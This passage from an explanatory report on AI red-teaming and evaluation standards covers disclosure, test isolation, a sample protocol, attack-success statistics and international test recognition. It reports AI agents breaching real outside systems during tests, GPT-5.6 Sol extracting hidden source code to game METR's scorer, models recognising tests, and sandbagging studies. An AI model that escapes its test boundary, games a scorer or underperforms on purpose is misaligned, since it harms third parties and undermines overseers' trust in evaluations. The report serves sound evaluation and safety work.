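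Developers and the public should not receive the same report of the findings. The developer needs the working attacks immediately. The public needs to know which version was tested, what access the testers had, how many hours they spent, how many attacks succeeded and whether the developer fixed the flaws, none of which would help an attacker much. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker in private, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. An attack on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, so other developers may need a private warning too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists on its *Publications* page an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a February 2026 progress report on how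 it shares information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Test material also needs to be kept secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass the tests. According to Executive Gov, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models with sequestered (withheld) data. If a procedure doesn't specify what to keep secret, testers may publish too little for anyone to judge their work, or they may publish instructions that others could misuse.

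### Why the test environment belongs in the standard

In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the test, at several organisations. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a combination of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed its production database. In other cases, four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached third parties' systems.

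It also happened to UK AISI, a government institute. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

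These incidents would justify safety rules for test laboratories even if nobody wanted to compare results, but the test environment also affects the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because a model may look up the answers. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. A laboratory with an open connection may therefore record a high score that partly reflects searching, while one without a connection may underestimate what the model could do with an attacker's usual tools. Their scores could differ even if both laboratories followed every other rule.

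Since the incidents, developers have moved towards isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train frontier models without live internet access and should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other systems, as its only protection. The company also tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, but simulation can restore some of the realism. In September 2026, UK AISI used simulations to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks. An isolated model may still work out that it is being tested. In April, the institute placed an AI agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed part of its research timeline. The Network wants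 evaluators to report any sign that a model recognised the test alongside the results.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA (the signals intelligence agency) issued the first detailed guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", but the practices concern AI agents that exist now.

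Before a test, the organisation should give the agent only the access it needs, tell it clearly what is out of bounds and restrict its network connections, where possible to a list of approved destinations. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weak points frequently. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later stages, in which organisations should monitor the harness, the host computer and the network as well as the model, and place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its boundary. If one has, they should shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including actions that the system blocked. Before restarting, they should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised,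 even if it used those systems only to reach another target.

Under the practices, organisations should use people and AI systems to red-team their own containment measures before relying on the measures. They should use AI systems for this only where stray actions could not harm critical systems.

The agencies' definition of an incident is too narrow for red-teaming, though. It covers "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversarial source told the agent to take. Suppose a tester tricks an agent into attacking a simulated company, and a faulty setting sends the attack to a real one. The agent arguably followed an adversary's instructions, so the event might not count as a control incident, even though the real company would suffer the same damage. A red-teaming standard would need a definition that includes any effect on a system outside the agreed test, whoever caused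 it.

The guidance is likely to change. On 2 November NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on its May workshop on AI incidents. The report's list of future work includes updating the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### A one-page protocol

The following protocol shows what the decisions could look like. **All names and figures are invented**, and the test requests would stay confidential.

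| Matter | Rule in the invented protocol |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model gives substantial help with breaking into an organisation's network |
| Assumed attacker | One person with ordinary IT training, a paid account and a month to spare |
| Model | Version 7.1 exactly as customers will get it, safeguards on; a second copy with safeguards off for comparison |
| Access | Customer accounts; the developer keeps them open and records when it would have closed them |
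| Effort budget | Six testers for 40 hours each, 240 hours in all; $5,000 for computing |
| Testers | Three network security specialists and three specialists in AI safeguards; fixed fee; declared interests |
| Elicitation | 40 test requests: 30 for practice and 10 that the organiser keeps sealed; any language, long conversations and automated tools allowed |
| Success | One method obtains substantial help on at least 7 of the 10 sealed requests |
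| Judges | Two outside experts who do not know which method produced an answer; a third settles disagreements |
| Stopping rule | The team uses all 240 hours and logs the hour of each success; it may submit up to five methods for the sealed requests |
| Environment | The model's tools run on an isolated network; nobody carries out its advice; a supervisor watches live and stops the test if anything reaches an outside system |
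| Retest | Repeat every successful method on the repaired version, then 60 hours of new attempts by the same team |
| Report | Full log to the developer and a government institute within two days; public summary after 30 days, without methods or requests |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards |

The organiser runs each submitted method on the sealed requests, and the testers learn only whether it succeeded. Otherwise they could adjust their wording to those ten requests, and the requests would be useless for the retest.

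Suppose the team finds a successful method after 90 hours and another after 210. The developer repairs both weaknesses and submits version 7.2. Neither method works on the new version, but 25 hours into the retest the team finds a variation that does. For version 7.1, the public summary would report two successful methods in 240 hours, the first found after 90. For version 7.2, it would report one new method in 60 hours, found after 25. If the protocol had required only a repeat of the old attacks, the developer could truthfully have announced that every known weakness was fixed.

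The team returned to test the repaired model with 240 hours of experience, so the fact that it broke after 25 hours instead of 90 does not show that the repair made the model weaker. The summary has to mention that the same people did both tests. A new team with a full budget would produce a fairer comparison, but it would take four times as many working hours.

Other choices in the protocol are open to dispute. An attacker with one month may seem too weak to anyone who worries about hostile states, and six testers with 240 hours between them only roughly approximate one person working for a month. The requirement that a method work on 7 of 10 requests excludes one that works on only 2, even if those 2 would do the most damage. The protocol also doesn't say whether a model that breaks after 90 hours is fit for release, so whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk has to decide that.

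### What the existing drafts cover

No published guide yet contains all of this. The Network's guide expressly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, but it has usable rules for several rows of the table. Its rules on identifying the model version, dividing test items, checking automated judges and keeping logs would need little change. Under the guide, evaluators who try to bypass safeguards during a capability test should also document their methods and the effects. But the guide has no rules on the assumed attacker, the hours or qualifications of human attackers, or the testing of a fix.

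The Network's members excluded several other activities, including evaluations of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended users as third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Automated tests are a sensible starting point for these users. The Network has said that it may address the excluded areas in future publications.

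The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a public draft in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, from choosing them to analysing and reporting the results. Smith reports that CAISI wants evaluators to state the uncertainty of their scores and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. CAISI also recognises that benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. Red-teaming usually has all three features, so a drafter could borrow the reporting rules but would have to write most of the testing rules from scratch.

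Britain has started from developers' practices. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. The institute argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A red-teaming procedure that begins only when a model is ready for release would miss those early risks. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Its earlier work is closer to a red-teaming protocol and includes core principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, proposed in February 2025, and a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, proposed that July.

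The Frontier Model Forum covers the subject in many short papers. Its list includes early best practices for safety evaluations (July 2024), reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations (March 2025), third-party assessments (August 2025) and multilingual evaluations of weapons and cyber risks (July 2026). The only title specifically about red-teaming dates from October 2023, before most of the methods and incidents in this section.

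| Document | Main subject | Place of red-teaming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Outside its focus | Public draft, January 2026 |
| The Network's guide | Automated evaluations with existing tests | Expressly excluded | Published July 2026, voluntary |
| UK AISI's statement | Practices for developing frontier models | Not its main subject | Published October 2026, voluntary |
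| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Incidents during training and evaluation | A way to test containment | Published October 2026, voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum's papers | Safety evaluations and risk management | One paper, from 2023 | Industry guidance |
| ISO/IEC Part 7 | Red-teaming of AI systems | Its whole subject | In development as a Technical Specification |

The ISO/IEC draft is therefore the natural place for a shared procedure. Its scope allows every row of the invented protocol but guarantees none of them, because a team can plan, execute and report a test without a minimum number of hours or a common definition of success.

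The drafters could take much of the text on versions, scoring and logs from the Network and much of the text on the environment from the US agencies. They would have to write the rules on effort, qualifications, independence and retesting largely themselves. Developers are likely to resist those rules most, since each takes time before a launch or gives an outsider some control over it.

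## Why can two red teams reach different results on the same model?

Two competent red teams can test the same model and correctly report success rates of 0.5 per cent and 92 per cent. The number of attempts alone can cause this gap, if one team tries each request once and the other tries it 500 times. The teams may also use different software, requests and judges, and the model may behave differently from one test to the next.

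### How repeated attempts change the rate

Published attack success rates often measure something other than the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers usually count goals, such as getting help with one particular fraud, rather than attempts, and many count a goal as met if any of several attempts at it succeeds. The rate for the same model then rises with the number of attempts per goal.

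Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, like throws of a die. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
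| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study had compared two attack methods on the same model using different numbers of attempts. The study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an established one. The researchers had generated one answer per request with the established method, but 392 with their own, from which a program picked the most promising. With 392 attempts, a request that works once in 100 attempts on average will work at least once 98 per cent of the time. The two figures therefore cannot show that the new method is better.

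Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attack methods and sent them to one of the models without using any attack method. They sent each request 50 times, with settings that made the model's answers more varied. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best attack method in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge. Much of the success attributed to skilful attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

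The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, some requests are much harder than others, and an average does not show this. If every request has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63 per cent of the requests. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average per attempt is also 1 per cent, but 100 attempts at each will succeed on only 1 per cent of the requests.

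Human testers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But they may keep trying variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, further variations add very little. The developer may also close the testers' accounts partway through the test.

### What a clean result proves

If a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would withstand 300 independent attempts about 5 per cent of the time. When a large number of attempts, n, all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n.

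If 0.5 per cent of attacks on a model succeed, a red team that makes 300 attempts has about a 22 per cent chance of finding no successes. An attacker who then made 500 attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Two teams could each make 300 attempts on this model, and one could easily find nothing while the other found two successes, without either having made a mistake.

A team needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01 per cent. The limit also applies only to attempts like the ones the team made. If 300 attempts by beginners fail, that is some evidence about how other beginners would do, but very little about how an expert would do with a method that none of them knew.

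Chance also affects results above zero. Suppose two teams follow identical rules, each draws its own 40 requests from the same large pool, and the true success rate is 30 per cent. Their reported rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more about four times in ten.

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty using statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes three common faults in benchmark analysis: analysts may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. A typical confusion would be to treat a score on 40 particular questions as a score on all questions of that kind.

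Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state their statistical model. The kind they use can estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty, which would help a red team decide how to spend its time. Repeating the same 40 requests makes the estimated rate for each one more certain, but only new requests can reduce the uncertainty that comes from having picked those 40. The method suits automated attacks better than human ones, because human attackers choose each attempt based on the last.

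### The harness and the budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test. It recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim the test is meant to support. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use one shared harness, or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack the assumed attacker could credibly mount.

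In OpenAI's own cyber tests, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work, which kept the relevant information available during long tasks. A team whose harness lacked this feature would have reported a weaker model. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts tested the same model's safeguards with a custom harness that automatically reapplied a method of getting past them throughout long tasks. A team that applied the same method by hand in a chat window might well have found it less effective.

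The budget, often measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), can matter as much as the harness. OpenAI reports that performance in UK AISI's simulated cyber attacks improved by up to 59 per cent when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at the highest budget. "Up to" suggests that this was the largest gain, not a typical one, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means a relative increase or percentage points.

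UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Because longer tasks generally need more tokens, a small budget cuts them off first. A team that limits tokens to save money may therefore miss the abilities that matter most for security.

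A smaller token budget saves little money per run. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security firm Irregular, reports that a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. About 8 per cent of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely.

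More tokens do not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. It let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted their best answer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (upper end) | Raised budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
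| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect a high starting budget. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving even though the usual budget is tiny.

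A weak model can also gain little from a large budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by the Network's members in which a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Two teams with very different budgets might therefore get similar results on that model but different results on a stronger one.

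Results also depend on the feedback a red team receives during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added about 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only about 9 when it did not. A red team that sees the judge's verdict after every attempt probably has a similar advantage over one that sees all the verdicts at the end.

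These experiments measured models' capabilities, not how much a larger budget would help someone attack their safeguards. OpenAI expects budget to matter for such attacks too, but warns that testing with a budget far beyond the assumed attacker's means can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. It therefore recommends that testers report the expected cost of each success where they can measure it. A 2 per cent success rate is worrying if each attempt costs $1, but much less so if each costs $50,000.

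### The requests and the judge

A success rate means little if the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests in the comparison of attack methods and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. For political activities, the original researchers had reported success rates above 80 per cent on two OpenAI models and concluded that the company's ban on them was not working. But answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A second team with ten seriously harmful requests could have found a much lower rate on the same models.

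Judges also make errors. Suppose a share *a* of the attacks truly succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported success rate is then TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge scores about 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge correctly counts 76 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the harmless answers as successes, so the reported success rate is 46 per cent. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent, and the reported rate is 60 per cent. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors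 on its answers.

The judges that classify responses as harmful or safe can be less accurate on some models than on others. One group of researchers noticed that both of their judges often mistook a particular type of safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, for each attack method.

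False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they should be in a well-protected frontier model. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless answers. The measured success rate will be almost 6 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the flagged successes will be false. A team that has people check each flagged answer would arrive at about 0.9 per cent from the same answers.

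Red teams can also reach different results because they treat refusals differently. A refusal is a good result in a safeguard test, but in a capability evaluation it hides what the model might have been able to do. For this reason, OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples refusals affected. A team that leaves the safeguards on and scores every refusal as a failed task may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, while a team that removes the safeguards may quickly find it.

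### When the model exploits the scorer

A model can get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer file or changing the test that checks its work. Teams have to decide how to count such a run, and their decision can affect the result more than anything they measured.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from a first-pass figure of about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had exploited the scorer.

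The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
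| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Excluding such runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

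Two teams with the same rule could still disagree, because each has to detect the cheating first. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A team could therefore increase cheating unintentionally and report a lower ability as a result.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model suspects it is being tested, the results may not show how it behaves otherwise. In a safeguard test, it might refuse more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. In a capability evaluation, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that doesn't show they would do so unprompted.

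Apollo, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reasons to believe that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. The model might have answered differently if it had believed that the consequences were real.

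OpenAI had given Apollo access to the model's reasoning. A team without that access would have seen only the correct answers and could have published a clean result with no warning. Even full access may not be enough, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. Two teams may therefore get different success rates because one built a more convincing test environment, and neither may be able to find out.

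### Why scoring should stay the same while prompts may differ

The Network's rule that scoring should always be comparable, even where prompts differ, prevents some of these disagreements. Evaluators have to keep a prompt fixed if they want to know whether it works better with one model than with another, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the best it can do.

A model's score depends on how evaluators combine the results of several attempts. The Network advises them to document the rule they use, because the best of ten attempts measures something different from the average of the ten.

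This seems to conflict with the argument of Chouldechova and colleagues that success rates are comparable only if the attacks take place under the same conditions. Both positions can hold if "conditions" means the limits on the attackers rather than the prompts they write. For example, two teams can attack in completely different ways while both estimating what specialists could achieve in 240 hours with an ordinary account.

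A red-teaming result depends on the team's skill as well as on the model. If one team tests the first model and another tests the second, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the teams. If both teams test both models and find the first easier to break, the ranking is much more credible, even if their success rates are far apart. This doubles the work, which is probably why it is not usually done.

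A shared harness can itself bias results. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex, its coding tool, as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents, but one developer's tool may suit that developer's models best. OpenAI's alternative, a set of harnesses chosen in advance, would be fairer if the harnesses came from several sources. Evaluators should not change their choice halfway through a series. When METR moved to new software and expanded its tasks, it retested models under the new setup so that a change in method would not be mistaken for progress.

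### What can a reader conclude from two reports?

Suppose two teams, North and South, test the same model on the same 40 requests. North makes one attempt at each and succeeds on 2 (5 per cent). South makes up to ten attempts at each and succeeds on 18 (45 per cent). The extra attempts could explain most of this difference, even if South's testers are no more skilled. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a team making up to ten attempts at each request should succeed on about 16 of the 40.

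Another possibility is that 2 of the requests are easy and the other 38 nearly impossible. Ten attempts by North's method would then still have succeeded on about 2, so South would have needed a better method or a more lenient judge to get its result. The published rates fit both explanations.

South's log can help to decide between them. Counting only South's first attempt at each request shows roughly what South would have reported under North's rule, though a team that knows it has ten attempts may use the first one to explore. If 2 or 3 successes remain, the extra attempts probably explain the gap. If 12 remain, something else explains it, and the next step is to have one judge grade both teams' answers again. Any gap that remains after that must come from the attackers, the harness, the version of the model or chance.

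Readers can correct for a difference in the number of attempts only by shortening the longer test, because they cannot find out what North would have achieved with nine more attempts. They also need complete logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing data was not detailed enough.

Some conclusions don't require correcting for differences between teams. A single successful attack, confirmed by experts, shows that this version of the model can fail in that way, even if many other teams find no failures. A team that tests a model before and after a repair, with the same effort, judge and kinds of attack, can show whether those attacks have become harder.

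Separate reports on two models cannot show which is safer unless the teams worked under the same limits and scored results the same way. Even then, the difference may come from the teams. Success rates alone also cannot show that a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how many people will try to misuse it, how hard they will try, and how much damage one success could do.

The standardized format promised in Paris would therefore have to require the number of attempts per request, the budget, the harness, the scoring rule and the judge's measured error rates. According to the Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members agree that report templates help others reproduce results, but participants in their 2025 discussions with industry reached no consensus on how flexible the templates should be. If evaluators may leave those details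 out, governments could receive success rates that look comparable but were measured differently.

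## How could a test done in one country be accepted in another?

No agreement so far obliges a government to accept another government's red-teaming result. A developer that releases a model in forty countries could therefore face forty tests for the same weakness. More likely, the few countries with capable institutes will each run their own tests and the rest will run none. Countries could improve on this without adopting identical AI rules. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, companies would save money if countries used the same tests, even if the tests were mandatory in one country and voluntary in another.

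A government can also accept another government's test data without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. If a Canadian institute gets dangerous help from a model in 3 of 40 attempts, Norway can rely on that count and still decide that three is too many, even if Canada does not.

### What the Network's members have tried

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises, which show how far their institutes are from being able to rely on each other's data.

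| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2024 | Presented in February 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
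| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Judging | Comparison with known answers | One language model and human graders | Two language models and human graders; automatic scoring for cybersecurity |

For the pilot, the three institutes chose a model that anyone can download. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for it, but they wanted to compare their testing methods, not assess the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first reported a score of 89.9 per cent, the United Kingdom 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation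 Models*. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. A government relying only on Singapore's first report would have thought the model's error rate was nearly three times the rate found in the American test.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team recorded a score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions; none of the teams had made a mistake. The institutes found it more informative to report a range of scores from different prompting strategies than a single score, and they discussed registering methods in advance.

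The multilingual exercise was closer to red-teaming, because its prompts included attempts to make the models override their instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while the other institutes helped to translate the prompts and grade the answers. Only Japan and Australia repeated a test on their own systems, each in one language. The exercise therefore mainly tested whether institutes could grade in the same way.

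Human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, so an institute cannot assume that a model performs best in English.

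The language model used as judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. Human graders also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Most languages had only a few graders, and the published results come from a single run.

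In the agent exercise, the models could use tools, such as a simulated email account, to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks on leaks and fraud, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. One judge model disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. With judges this unreliable, a foreign government would need to know who had graded the answers before it could use the results.

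Even a correctly graded result could mislead another country. On tasks about leaks, the weaker model passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders who examined the Farsi results suspected that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in that language, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. A government that accepted the result as evidence of good safeguards could overestimate the safety of the next version.

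Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They began with the same settings, then varied them one at a time. They also found faults in the tests. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. If every institute uses the same faulty task, their results may agree and still underestimate the model's abilities.

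*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as better testing methods, not a ranking of models. The exercises were useful for that purpose, but they leave two gaps as preparation for mutual recognition. Human attackers did not freely try to break a frontier model's safeguards in any of them. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not among the participants in either of the later exercises, although the cybersecurity teams used an American version of one benchmark.

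South Korea and Singapore have since come closer to what recognition requires. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the two countries' institutes tested whether agents leaked data during the same 12 everyday tasks, such as customer service. Each institute built its own software for the test, so agreement between them is more meaningful than agreement between graders who all read output from the same software. The institutes found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle data, which a test that checks only the final answer would miss.

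### When language and law change the result

The best evidence on human red-teaming across borders comes from Singapore. In late 2024, its digital regulator, IMDA, and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a challenge in which participants tried to draw cultural stereotypes out of four models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute counted over 350 participants across nine countries in *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They worked in English and their regional languages, and IMDA told them to write as ordinary users rather than attackers.

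IMDA wrote in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the organisers wanted countries to be able to "rely on each other's results". At the in-person event, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology submitted 2,209 model answers that they considered biased, and trained graders confirmed 1,335 of them. Online participants submitted 3,104, of which graders confirmed 1,887. The graders rejected about four in ten submissions from each group, so a country that counted the testers' own claims would have reported far more failures than one that used trained graders.

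Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the confirmed failures. This figure is a share of all failures, not a failure rate, so it does not show that the models failed more than twice as often in those languages. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' command of each language also affected the results somewhat. Still, the figure is consistent with the lower scores for most languages in the Network's multilingual exercise.

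The countries chose to look for different forms of bias, each picking those that worried it most. Malaysia and Singapore chose race, religion and socio-economic status, while Vietnam chose gender, age and geography. India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance, neither of which was among the standard categories. An Indian regulator might therefore learn nothing about caste bias from even an excellent American test.

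In 2026 IMDA repeated the challenge with over 80 participants from 14 countries, who tried to extract hidden information from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but got the information from the same app immediately with one simple question in Khmer. One example doesn't show how often this happens. The scoring method is more useful for mutual recognition, because testers succeeded only if they obtained a particular hidden text. Nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful, and a success in Khmer meant the same as a success in English. Tests of data leaks and some cyberattacks can use a hidden text in this way, but tests of many other dangerous abilities can't.

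Countries with different laws may grade the same answer differently. During the multilingual exercise, Canadian graders came across a prompt meant to tempt the models into helping violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems. In Canada the copyright had expired in 2016, fifty years after Eliot's death, so helping was harmless. In Britain, where copyright lasts seventy years after death, the same help could be a violation. A government that wants to use foreign results therefore needs the models' answers, or at least a secure way to inspect them, so that its own experts can grade them again under its own law.

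### What makes a foreign result trustworthy

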